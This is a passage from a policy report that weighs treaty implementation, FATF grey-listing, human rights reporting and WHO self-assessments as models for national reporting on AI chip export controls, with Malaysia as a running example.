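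Many members joined without such laws. In 2003, only 61 of 154 members had penalties for failing to declare. As of July 2025, only 119 of 193 had fully adopted rules for reporting the production of Schedule 3 chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Some of the others have no relevant plants and may not need the rules yet. Malaysia's planned data-centre law would serve the same purpose for chips as these reporting rules do for chemicals.

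Declarations of each year's activities are due by 31 March of the following year. By the 2026 deadline, 72 members had filed, including six that had nothing to declare, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A year earlier, 76 had filed on time and another 25 filed over the next 12 months. Belgium was a day late and Indonesia four months late, while Malaysia met the deadline in both years.

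These counts cannot be used to calculate a proper filing rate. About half the members sent a declaration for 2024, but the other half did not necessarily break the rules, because many have no relevant industry. The OPCW also cannot easily distinguish a country with no chemical plants from one whose officials never looked for them. A chip treaty could avoid this problem by requiring every member to file, even those with nothing to report.

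### The action plan of 2003

Six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, most members still lacked some of the laws it required. The OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003) found that 123 of 153 members had set up a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW, but only 51 had legislation covering all the key areas. That summer, OPCW staff had asked 97 governments about their progress, followed up by fax, email and telephone, and met 67 delegations, but received only 33 replies.

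In October the members adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). Article VII requires national laws, and the plan called it "imperative" for governments to set up an authority and enact legislation by November 2005. OPCW staff would publish regular progress reports and help any government that asked, using the organisation's budget and voluntary contributions. Members could choose to offer each other legal advice.

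The plan left open what would happen to governments that missed the deadline. According to an American diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, India and Iran accepted the word "imperative" once the text no longer referred to Article XII, the convention's article on penalties. Members could then choose between more help, more time and punishment.

By October 2005, 107 governments had asked for help and all had received some response, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). OPCW teams made 65 visits, usually combining a workshop for officials with work on a draft law. Seventy-eight governments received comments on drafts or help with writing them.

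The results at the deadline were modest, but they improved in the following years.

| Date | Members | With a national authority | With full legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | 153 | 123 (80%) | 51 (33%) |
| October 2005 | 174 | 147 (84%) | 59 (34%) |
| 2006 | 181 | 172 (95%) | 72 (40%) |
| September 2008 | 184 | 177 (96%) | 82 (45%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 192 (99%) | 130 (67%) |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because members agreed on new criteria in 2013. The new criteria cover the minimum laws every member needs and put the rules on declaring industrial plants in a separate list. By these criteria, 107 members had full legislation in 2013, and the number grew by 23 over the next 12 years.

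New members held down the percentages for 2005. Among the 155 states that had joined before the plan, the share with an authority rose from 81 to 90 per cent. Of the 19 that joined later, seven had an authority and only one had passed any legislation.

Setting up an authority was the easier task, since a government could give the title to an existing ministry. The OPCW found this was generally not enough. Some new authorities were provisional and lacked the legal power to do their work.

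When the deadline passed, members agreed to give countries more time and help. The OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) set new dates in 2006 and directed staff to focus on the countries that had done least. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, would contact any government that did not respond.

### What the legal help changed

Laws take time to pass, so most of the plan's effect, if it had one, came after its deadline. The number of members with full legislation rose by 12 in the year before the plan and by only 8 in the two years it ran. But governments had sent the OPCW 36 drafts for comment by October 2003 and 152 by October 2005, and 13 more members had full legislation by 2006. The OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Thirteenth Session* (2008) shows the increase continuing after that.

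In April 2004, six months into the plan, Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to pass much of the same legislation, which makes the effect of the OPCW's help harder to isolate. The OPCW's lawyers may have determined how quickly and how well parliaments acted on a duty that the Security Council had just reinforced. Every government that asked for help received it, so there is also no group of refused applicants for comparison.

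The plan's other parts may have mattered as much as the lawyers. The OPCW reported that political attention increased, particularly in some cases where other governments or its director-general approached a country directly. They could see from published lists which countries to approach.

The countries that started furthest behind have made progress, but most still lack full legislation. Of the 27 members without a national authority in October 2005, 12 had full legislation by July 2025, 6 had some, and 9, including Mozambique, Tanzania and Papua New Guinea, had none. Among the other members, 71 per cent had full legislation. In 2025, the OPCW attributed the remaining delays to causes such as elections, staff turnover, missing expertise and governments having more urgent problems. Outside lawyers can supply the expertise but can't put a bill on a parliament's agenda.

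States without implementing laws are less likely to report on their legislation. Only 9 of the 27 members with no such law answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, compared with about 77 per cent of other members. Donors would have to contact the remaining 18 themselves. Governments that do reply sometimes report fewer laws than they reported the year before, partly because officials have lost track of which laws their country has passed.

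Trade restrictions probably did little to get these laws passed. The convention restricts chemical exports to non-members, which gives countries a reason to join, but members without legislation kept their access. Members also applied the restrictions loosely. In 2003 only 72 enforced the requirement for end-use certificates on Schedule 3 exports to non-members, and just 37 of those did so by law. Cheap substitutes were not a factor, because companies could keep making most of the chemicals as long as they declared them.

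Inspections do more to make declarations accurate than to get governments to require them. A company that expects OPCW inspectors has a reason to keep accurate production records. But routine inspections cover plants that have already been declared, so they can't explain why a government passed the law requiring the declaration, and they can miss anything the declaration left out.

Syria's false declaration stood for years, although inspectors had good reasons to doubt it, and was corrected only after a change of government. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and the OPCW's staff later concluded that its declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. On 15 June 2026, a year and a half after the Assad government fell, the new authorities declared facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites that the old government had never listed, according to the Syrian Network for Human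 Rights (SNHR). The next month the OPCW approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*.

### What would work for AI chips

Chips are easier to count than gases because few factories make them and each chip has a serial number. An installed chip also usually stays in use for years, whereas refrigerant leaks away, so an inspector who misses a chip one year can look for it the next.

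Exporters' data would be the natural place to start, as they are for ozone. A secretariat could collect shipment data from the few countries that make chips and servers and send each importing country its total. The total would tell Malaysian officials how many chips to look for, though it would not give them the names Malaysia asked Washington for. A small country with no records could accept the total as its first declaration, as some developing countries could for 1986, and correct it as its own data improved. Smuggled chips would be missing from both the exporters' total and the importing country's declaration.

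The ozone offices would also be fairly cheap to copy. A chip office in a country with few data centres might need only one or two people, but it would need them every year. It would also need a law giving it the power to demand records, because without one its paid officials would be in the same position as the OPCW's provisional authorities.

Air sampling cannot detect hidden chips. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, but a power reading is consistent with a wide range of chip counts, as at Speedmatrix's site in Malaysia. Nobody can measure the world's total computing power directly and subtract what governments declared. The nearest equivalent is chipmakers' production figures, which would show how many chips existed but not where the missing ones were.

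Chip products also change much faster than treaty lists. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 members were known to have it in force in their national law. Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100 to the B200 in about the same time. Some countries avoid the delay because their law refers directly to the convention's list and so updates without a new vote. A chip law could refer to a treaty list or use a measure of computing power such as TPP, though neither would settle who decides when to change the threshold.

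Rivalry is the hardest difference to deal with. Every country loses if the ozone layer thins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the same weapons for all its members. American chip controls, however, are meant to leave China with less computing power than the United States, so a government that reports accurately may be helping one trading partner against another. Replacement refrigerants also helped countries obey the ozone limits, whereas good, cheap Chinese chips would let buyers do without the suppliers whose controls they were supposed to report on.

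## The Financial Action Task Force: outside evaluation with a market penalty

In July 2025 Mozambique still had none of the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, although free legal help had been available for more than 20 years. A few months later, after Mozambique reformed its controls on dirty money, it left the "grey list" of countries where such controls are weak. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, keeps this list and sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. The standards are not a treaty, and they don't oblige anyone to help a country meet them. The grey list is therefore the best case for the view that pressure can work without a duty to assist.

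The G7 countries created the Task Force in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has 39 members, but nine regional bodies have extended its standards to more than 200 economies (Zerden, 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*). Most of those governments had no part in writing the rules.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a report from the government, which sends its laws, statistics and other evidence to a team of about five outside experts. The team includes legal, financial and law enforcement specialists and can ask for more documents. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) reports that the team usually spends about ten working days in the country. The Task Force's members discuss the team's report at least 27 weeks later, and the government can dispute the findings in the meantime. The members have the final say on the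 published text.

The experts grade laws and results separately. For laws, they rate the country against 40 recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. For results, they judge 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate the proceeds. The government has to show that its system works, so missing records count against it. In a similar evaluation of chip controls, Malaysia would have scored better on its laws than on its results.

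A country with enough poor grades becomes eligible for the grey list. It first gets time to improve. If it improves too little, FATF's members can list it at one of their three annual meetings. The government then commits to an action plan with deadlines, and it reports on its progress (FATF, 2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate black list.

Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole procedure in two years. It joined the grey list in October 2024 with a plan covering bank supervision, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 the members decided it had substantially completed the plan, and assessors visited to check that the reforms were real and would last. It left the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories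 in June. Four left in October and none joined, so 18 remained.

### How much faster listed countries passed laws

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. The number with strong laws against it rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 about six years later. The political scientist Julia Morse attributes much of this change to the task force's list, which took its present form in February 2010. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors punish listed countries more than governments do. She developed the argument in a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

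Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries passed strong laws. In 2009, about 20 per cent of the countries that the Task Force never listed already had one, while none of the countries it later listed did. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she explained that almost every listed country had a strong law within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over the same length of time. She also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to pass one.

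These figures may seem inconsistent, since 100 per cent is only four times 25. They fit together if "eight times" refers to the chance of passing a law in any given month:

chance of passing a law within *n* months = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)ⁿ

An unlisted country with a 25 per cent chance over five years has a monthly chance of about 0.48 per cent. Eight times that is 3.8 per cent a month, or about 90 per cent over five years.

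The comparison probably exaggerates the penalty's effect, because the Task Force also tells listed governments exactly which gaps to close, sets deadlines and checks progress. It does much less of this with unlisted countries, so some governments might have responded to the instructions alone. Morse's evidence suggests that money mattered too, since the countries that acted fastest were those where cross-border banking was most important. But such countries may also have more capable finance ministries. However, a lack of legal expertise is unlikely to explain why Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

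### How banks turn a list into a cost

The Task Force does not tell banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks don't have to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country. But they must judge how risky their customers are, and regulators fine them for doing it badly. In 2021, fines for failures in anti-money-laundering controls came to nearly $2 billion, according to Morse.

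A bank in New York may know little about a small importer in Manila, but it can easily add a country's listing to its risk model. It may then ask for more paperwork, hold payments for longer or turn the business away. This hurts local banks, exporters and families who receive money from relatives abroad. In the Philippines, companies that handle these transfers pressed the government to change the law. The listing gave banks, which normally resist regulation, a reason to demand it.

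The list also let powerful governments avoid an argument with listed countries. A listed country cannot easily lobby the Task Force to reverse the banks' response, because each bank has made its own decision.

### Whether money actually leaves

Researchers disagree about how large the market penalty is. Morse estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending to a country by about 14 per cent, but gaps in the data left only ten countries in that calculation. With all 47 listed countries included, the estimated fall is about 2 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Large banks also consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they may learn little from a country's place on one list.

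More frequent data suggest that listing reduces the money flowing into a country. Lagarda and Verastegui, economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, review a study by Collin and colleagues that used monthly records from the bank messaging network SWIFT and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. Lagarda and Verastegui themselves studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They used a large set of economic indicators to estimate what would have happened without listing, and separately looked for a sudden change when the Task Force published its decision. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, which would be $260 million to $520 million for a country that produces $20 billion a quarter.

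Under the second method, the drop at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, even though banks could often anticipate a listing. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The figures cover formal channels, so they may overstate the damage if some of the money moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrency.

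Governments may have acted because they feared a larger penalty than the one they faced. That would still suggest that pressure changes laws, but it would make the method harder to copy. A new list for chip controls would start without the Task Force's reputation, and governments might wait to see whether anyone acted on it.

### Laws without results

The Task Force's own grades show that countries have improved their laws much more than their results. According to CoinGeek, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law by 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The Basel Institute on Governance, a non-profit that ranks countries by money laundering risk, measured a smaller rise of 12 percentage points since 2013 among countries with available data. It put the average effectiveness score at only 28 per cent in 2023, down from 30 per cent in 2021. The 76 per cent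 figure is a share of countries and the 28 per cent figure is an average score, so they are not exactly comparable, but the gap is clearly wide.

The gap is especially striking for terrorist financing, where Morse found the fastest lawmaking. In 2025 the Task Force reported that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions it and its regional partners had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing, according to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (2025). Assessors are supposed to allow for a country's risks, so a country with few terrorists should not be marked down merely for having few cases to prosecute.

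Rich countries also fail to enforce some of their laws. When researchers posed as suspicious customers, only 30 per cent of the American firms they approached and 52 per cent of the British ones followed the rules on checking identity (Nershi, 2021, *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*). The Task Force's assessors spend ten days in a capital and mostly see what officials show them. Nershi instead used transaction records from cryptocurrency exchanges to measure how strictly countries applied a new law. She found large differences and concluded that the Task Force's evaluations do not measure enforcement well.

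Little is known about whether listing itself improves enforcement. Zerden points out that Morse's book does not test whether the standards reduce crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not measure this either. Morse says terrorist attacks tend to fall after a country passes a strong law, but a government that fears attacks may hire more police at the same time.

The Task Force has tried to close the gap by including enforcement in its action plans. Lebanon's plan calls for a sustained increase in money laundering investigations, prosecutions and convictions, in line with the country's risks. Côte d'Ivoire had to do more than pass laws, and it increased both investigations and prosecutions before it left the list. This is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can affect enforcement, though a government can also raise its totals by prosecuting easy cases. A chip agreement could set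 similar conditions, such as inspecting a number of data centres chosen by outsiders, which would make it harder for a government to pick easy cases.

### Who pays and who gets listed

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Banks were also cutting such ties for other reasons, including new capital rules and low profits. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020), a separate study of bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, linked international rules to less trade finance in weaker economies and lower exports.

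The poorest countries may lose less from being listed. Nershi compared each country on an earlier blacklist, which the Task Force began in 2000, with a weighted average of similar unlisted countries. About a third of the countries in her sample had lower GDP per person over the following decade than the comparison predicted. Poorer countries were almost unaffected, while richer ones with large service sectors suffered more. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise found larger losses in economies more open to trade and foreign capital. Listing therefore seems to do the most harm to developing countries that depend on foreign finance.

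The Task Force has asked banks to judge customers individually instead of cutting off whole countries. In October 2026 its members also agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little capacity, so that those countries can start with the most useful reforms, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). These changes should help with pointless paperwork, but they cannot make a bank reopen an unprofitable branch.

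Critics also say that politics decides who gets listed. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* argues that member countries' interests increasingly influence the process. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts only three places from the Global North on the 2025 list: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. The Task Force responded mildly when the Taliban retook Afghanistan, although people under UN terrorism sanctions then controlled the central bank.

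But the United States does not protect all its friends. Morse counted at least 18 official American allies on the list, and the Task Force also listed Turkey, a NATO member, and the United Arab Emirates. The United States undergoes evaluation itself, and members adopted its latest report in October 2026. Published criteria and outside assessors make favouritism harder, though they don't remove it. They also give the list credibility that a single government's list may lack. The European Commission tried to publish its own list in 2019 and failed.

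### The help behind the pressure

No rule required anyone to help Mozambique, but it had plenty of help. The foreword to *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) credits Mozambique's exit from the list partly to "intensive work" by the Basel Institute and other partners on the country's laws and its ability to recover stolen assets. The institute has an interest in praising its own work, but the help was real. Five other sub-Saharan countries left the list in the same year.

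Other organisations provide similar help. The International Monetary Fund has run a donor-funded programme on money laundering controls since 2009, and the World Bank gives governments a toolkit for assessing their own risks. The Task Force's regional bodies evaluate their members and keep working with them after they leave the list. Morse's comparison cannot separate the effect of this support from the effect of the threat, because a listed government has more reason to ask for advisers and donors have more reason to send them. Listing may also deter some donors. De Koker and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, linked listing to lower development aid and multilateral lending, although this result depends on the statistical method.

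The Task Force also offered help before it applied pressure. Nershi writes that in the late 1990s it and the G7 offered technical assistance to countries outside the group, and many adopted the standards. Those that refused tended to be small countries with large financial sectors, which earned money from secrecy. The blacklist of 2000 worked quickly on them, and the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama soon met all of the Task Force's demands. These countries already had the lawyers and regulators they needed to comply, but had chosen not to. They fit the account of Downs and colleagues, while the countries that accepted help fit that of Chayes and Chayes.

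Pressure has achieved much less where the state is weak. In the world's least developed countries, assessors put 84 per cent of the outcomes they graded in the lowest category, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Syria and Yemen were on the list in the 2010s and still on it in late 2026. A government at war cannot supervise banks in territory it does not control, however much it suffers from being isolated.

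Papua New Guinea may be a useful comparison with Mozambique. It too had no chemical weapons legislation in 2025, and it joined the grey list in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). If it reforms its financial laws in the next few years but still passes no chemical weapons law, a lack of legal skill will seem a poor explanation for the difference. Researchers would also need to record how much help it received with each.

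### Access to AI chips as a penalty

An evaluation could have similar force in countries that want chips for large data centres, such as Malaysia. When the United States acted against Megaspeed, lenders and landlords there pulled back, much like the banks in Morse's account. Published ratings of national chip controls would give lenders and server makers better information than rumours about the next American rule.

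However, the penalty would have little effect on some countries that matter. Almost every economy needs foreign banks, but a country can do without Nvidia's newest chips. A port that handles smuggled servers but has no large data centres would lose little, much as the poorest countries lost little from the blacklist of 2000. Buyers could also turn to Chinese chips as these improve, whereas a bank that loses access to dollars has no comparable substitute.

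The US government would control most of the penalty. It can already require licences for chips going to any country it adds to its list, without an outside evaluation. Taiwan and South Korea make essential parts of the chips, but US law also covers many of their exports. The US seems unlikely to bind itself to an international body's ratings, because it would then have to supply countries it distrusted if they scored well and restrict allies that scored badly.

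A less ambitious arrangement would resemble the Task Force more closely. Outside experts would grade each country's chip controls and publish the results, and exporting governments, lenders and sellers would decide how to respond. The United States could not veto a good grade, although it could still block chip exports to that country. Its own controls would have to undergo the same evaluation, or other governments would have good reason to see the grades as American trade policy. China would probably reject the grades anyway, since a high grade would mean that a country was good at keeping chips from Chinese buyers.

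An export-control penalty would be easier to lift than the Task Force's in one respect, because Washington can restore a country's licences in a day, whereas neither the Task Force nor any government can order private banks to return. But a company that has moved a planned data centre from Johor to another country may not bring it back. Evaluators would therefore need to warn governments early and give them time to fix gaps before publishing a failing grade. A ministry that lacked the money or trained staff to fix them would need someone to provide what was missing during that time.

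## Human rights and health treaties: do self-reports change conduct, and are they accurate?

Some of the best statistical evidence that self-reporting can change conduct comes from the work of the UN committees that review governments' human rights reports, although these committees can do little about a government that files late or ignores their advice. They have no backing comparable to that of the banks, which give the Financial Action Task Force's grades much of their force. Public health offers a better check on the accuracy of self-reports, because governments score their own readiness for epidemics every year and outside experts have scored many of the same countries.

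### How a human rights review works

The UN has nine main human rights treaties, each with a committee of 10 to 23 independent experts elected by the treaty's members. Eight of the treaties require governments to report every two to five years, while the treaty on enforced disappearances requires only a first report. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, put the total at about 129 reports a year by 2017.

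Officials gather the relevant laws and statistics and write the report. The committee reads it alongside "shadow reports" from campaign groups, and usually invites a delegation to Geneva for two or three meetings of three hours each. One of its experts leads the questioning, pointing out missing information, national laws that conflict with the treaty, and earlier recommendations that the government has not acted on. The committee then publishes new recommendations. Most lawyers consider these non-binding, but the government is supposed to explain in its next report what it did about them.

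Some committees now send their questions first and accept the answers as the report. This suits a ministry with few staff, which can work through a list instead of describing its whole legal system.

Throughout the 1980s, a Soviet-coordinated group of members prevented the committees from passing judgement on individual countries, and this changed only after the Cold War. A committee on chip controls might never be able to criticise individual countries if its members answered to the US and Chinese governments.

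### What the statistics show

For *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2018) read all 621 reports that governments sent to the women's rights committee between 1982 and 2014, and compared each country's history of reporting and review with its record on women's rights. They found that reporting had a "significant positive effect". In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Simmons and Creamer (2019) studied the Convention against Torture and found that repeated reviews were associated with fewer violations of "physical integrity rights", a category that includes torture.

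"Significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation. It says nothing about how large the improvement was.

According to Creamer and Simmons, states that reported were at first no better at respecting rights than states that did not, which counts against the objection that well-behaved governments may be more willing to report. Under the torture convention, whether a government was willing to let individuals complain to the committee predicted filing much better than how much it tortured people. They also studied the cumulative effect of many reviews over time, rather than only comparing countries that had filed a report with countries that had not.

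When estimating whether reporting reduces abuse, a statistical model can allow for a country's wealth and past conduct, but it has no data on what a new government intends. Suppose a new government sets up a human rights office that submits the overdue reports and retrains the police. Torture then falls after the reports arrive, but mainly because of the training.

Outside help probably does not explain the whole result. The UN human rights office expanded its training for governments in 2015, after the period these studies cover. It had offered some training since the 1990s, so the studies do not show what reporting achieves without any assistance, but they do suggest that a duty to report can do some good without anything like the ozone treaty's fund.

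Richer countries are still much more likely to report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier study by the same pair, found that filing under the torture convention depended heavily on institutional capacity and on whether neighbouring countries filed. Only five of the 188 countries that belonged to the women's rights convention in 2016 had never sent a first report, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a law school's summary of the 2018 study.

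Later reports are less regular. Governments sent the women's rights committee 182 reports between 2007 and 2014, roughly half of the 376 or so it would have received if all 188 treaty members had reported every four years. Some of the missing reports may not have been breaches, since the committee sometimes lets a government combine several overdue reports into one.

Creamer and Simmons scored the reports themselves on whether governments admitted shortcomings and described measures to fix them. They found that reports generally became more candid, though the trend was weaker in recent years for two of the four treaties they examined. In 1990, fewer than a tenth of the reports on civil and political rights contained useful statistics. Many more do now, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the figures are accurate. A government would therefore get the same credit for invented prison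 statistics as for accurate ones.

### Why reporting might work, and whether it would for chips

Creamer and Simmons suggest that reporting works by teaching officials, exposing them to peer pressure, giving campaigners and journalists material, and supplying courts with legal arguments. They show that the conditions for each mechanism exist but do not test which mechanisms cause the improvement. This gap matters for export controls because only some of these mechanisms would work in a secretive licensing agency.

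Governments should be able to learn from each other in chip reviews much as they do in human rights reviews. When Chile's delegation met the women's rights committee in 2018, a member from the Bahamas suggested prosecuting human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. A chip committee could likewise tell Malaysian prosecutors how Singapore used fraud charges in its server case. But the delegation has to include someone who can use the advice. Latin American governments typically send more than a dozen people to human rights reviews, including officials from the ministries that have to carry out the treaty. If Malaysia sent only its diplomats in Geneva, its permit office and customs would learn little.

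Companies can also learn from having to report. A 2010 American law made firms disclose whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in Congo. In the first reports, most said they could not tell. Creamer and Simmons note that some then began to investigate their suppliers, and that outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. Server makers asked where their chips end up might also be unable to tell at first, then improve in the same way. However, the minerals law carried penalties, which the human rights treaties lack.

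The committees try to sound like advisers and mix praise with mild criticism, because research on persuasion suggests that people resist being shamed. This kind of peer pressure could work in private, with licensing officers from several countries questioning each other without publishing buyers' names. But governments do not always take the meetings as friendly advice, and a group of small states complained that the process could resemble "an appearance before a court". A committee also has few options when it gets a poor answer. One member told Colombia's delegation that its replies were vague and evasive, but he could not send an inspector to find out more.

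Campaign groups would be harder to replace. The 182 reports on women's rights drew 1,026 shadow reports, or between five and six each, and about a third of these came from groups based in the country concerned. In Ecuador, a foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that contradicted the government's account, and the torture committee included the discrepancy in its findings. Chip smuggling in Malaysia has no comparable victims to report it, and a landlord whose tenant ships servers away may prefer not to know. Outsiders can still find evidence, as journalists did with serial numbers in the Shanghai case, but they depend on leaks and commercial trade data.

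Creamer and Simmons searched newspapers in Latin America and found that coverage of the treaties jumped in the year of a review and stayed above its earlier level the year after. But journalists cannot write much about a confidential report on licences, and when they do cover chip controls, readers may favour the data centres, which bring investment, over restrictions that mainly serve American security.

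Courts would add the least to a reporting duty on chip controls. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has cited committee findings many times, including 22 sets of recommendations in a case about Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, but no international court hears complaints from people harmed by a country's weak chip controls.

Legislative activity is also uncertain evidence that reporting changes conduct. After its 2002 review under the women's rights convention and a 2004 follow-up, Argentina passed several reforms, and its legislators often cited particular articles of the convention. Mexican legislators mentioned the convention and the committee's advice more often than other legislators in the region, yet violence and discrimination persisted during the first 20 years after Mexico joined. The reviews may have helped Mexico with implementation while enforcement lagged, and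 chip controls carry the same risk.

### The case against

The most serious challenge comes from Jasper Krommendijk, a Dutch legal scholar who studied how officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland responded to the committees. According to Creamer and Simmons, he concluded from interviews that officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the process. All three countries are rich democracies with capable ministries, so a lack of staff or expertise is unlikely to explain this unwillingness.

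His findings and the statistical ones may both be right. Finland has less to learn about preventing torture than a country where the police routinely use it, so reviews could change little in Finland and still improve the worldwide average. Interviews also depend on what officials remember, and may miss campaigners who used a recommendation years later. But a better worldwide average doesn't guarantee improvement in any particular weak state. Among low-income countries, joining the women's rights convention improved women's health in democracies but not elsewhere, as one would expect if pressure from voters and campaigners matters.

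In export controls, Singapore most resembles the countries Krommendijk studied. It has capable officials and a stated policy of not enforcing other countries' controls, so those officials might answer a committee's questions fully without changing anything. A country such as Indonesia has more to learn but fewer officials to send to the committee.

### A queue of unread reports

A review can only help if the committee conducts it. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, describes a "profound crisis" in the UN's human rights system. According to ISHR, one committee has a backlog of 54 reports, a delay of nearly five years, and more than 30 member states have never been reviewed.

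Lack of money is a large part of the problem. Committee members are unpaid, and the UN has cut meeting time and frozen staff posts. One committee lost its August 2025 session and met online instead, according to the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. The children's rights committee had already stopped following up on its most urgent recommendations because it lacked staff.

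The committees have tried to save time. In March 2026 the disability rights committee piloted a fast track for the poorest countries and small island states, scheduling a meeting as soon as a first report arrives. The United Nations says the committees' chairs have also discussed a fixed eight-year timetable for reviews. The shorter procedure, which starts with the committee's questions, was supposed to become standard, but some committees are opting out, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies*.

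Long delays in reviewing reports defeat much of their purpose. By the time reviewers send questions, the officials who wrote the report may have changed jobs and its figures may be out of date. Delays also put governments that file at a disadvantage, since those that send nothing do not have to wait. A chip treaty would therefore need funding for enough staff to read the reports. If 150 states reported every year and one analyst could properly review 15 reports a year, the secretariat would need ten analysts just to review them.

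### Health: marking one's own work

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to be able to detect outbreaks, report serious ones and respond to them. Nearly all governments also assess themselves each year for the World Health Organization (WHO), choosing a level from 1 to 5 on each of 35 indicators, such as laboratory testing. WHO turns the levels into percentages, so level 3 counts as 60 per cent.

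The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in late 2013, led many experts to doubt that self-assessment was enough. In 2016 WHO and its partners began offering a voluntary Joint External Evaluation. The government scores itself, then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week and the two sides agree on final scores. More than 100 countries have now had one.

Governments have tended to score themselves higher in their annual reports than the joint evaluations did, although countries rated strong or weak in one were generally rated the same way in the other. A single figure for the gap is not very informative, because the two exercises use different indicators and often take place in different years.

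Suppose an external evaluation rates a country's laboratories at level 2 in 2017, and the government rates them at level 3 in 2019, a gap of 20 percentage points. The government may have exaggerated, but it may also have bought new equipment or answered a slightly easier question. The gap could even understate any exaggeration, because the government had a say in the external score.

It is also hard to tell whether poorer states exaggerate more. The scale would tend to produce a wider gap among them, because a country that deserves level 2 can overstate its score by up to three levels, while one that deserves level 5 cannot overstate it at all. Nearly all African governments took part in the first round of evaluations, but many in Western Europe and Latin America did not, so a comparison would leave out many rich countries. Poor governments may also have a reason to understate their scores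 if they think a low score will attract aid.

### What the scores missed about COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Haider and colleagues (2020) found that neither the external evaluations nor the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by outside researchers, correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. The index had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, and both then had very high death tolls. A larger study of 177 countries (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, *The Lancet*, 2022) also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with lower infection rates.

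The death counts may be part of the explanation. A well-prepared country tests more people and so records more of its COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries also have more older people, who were far more likely to die. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) and adjusted them for age. On this measure, countries with higher scores on the index had lower death rates.

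This partly supports the scores, but outsiders compile the index. A self-assessment covers much the same laboratories and emergency plans with less independence, so it is unlikely to predict better. Neither kind of score measures whether a government will act on its plans. A president could ignore the results from excellent laboratories, just as a minister could tell officials not to enforce a good export control law against a large investor.

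A chip treaty that judged countries by the number of violations they found would penalise those that looked hardest, which is also the problem with relying on official death counts.

### A duty to collaborate, and a mechanism to find money

The health regulations go further on assistance than most reporting regimes. Under Article 44, states "shall undertake to collaborate with each other, to the extent possible", including by providing technical help and raising money for countries that need it. As with the Arms Trade Treaty, the duty is binding, but each government decides what is possible.

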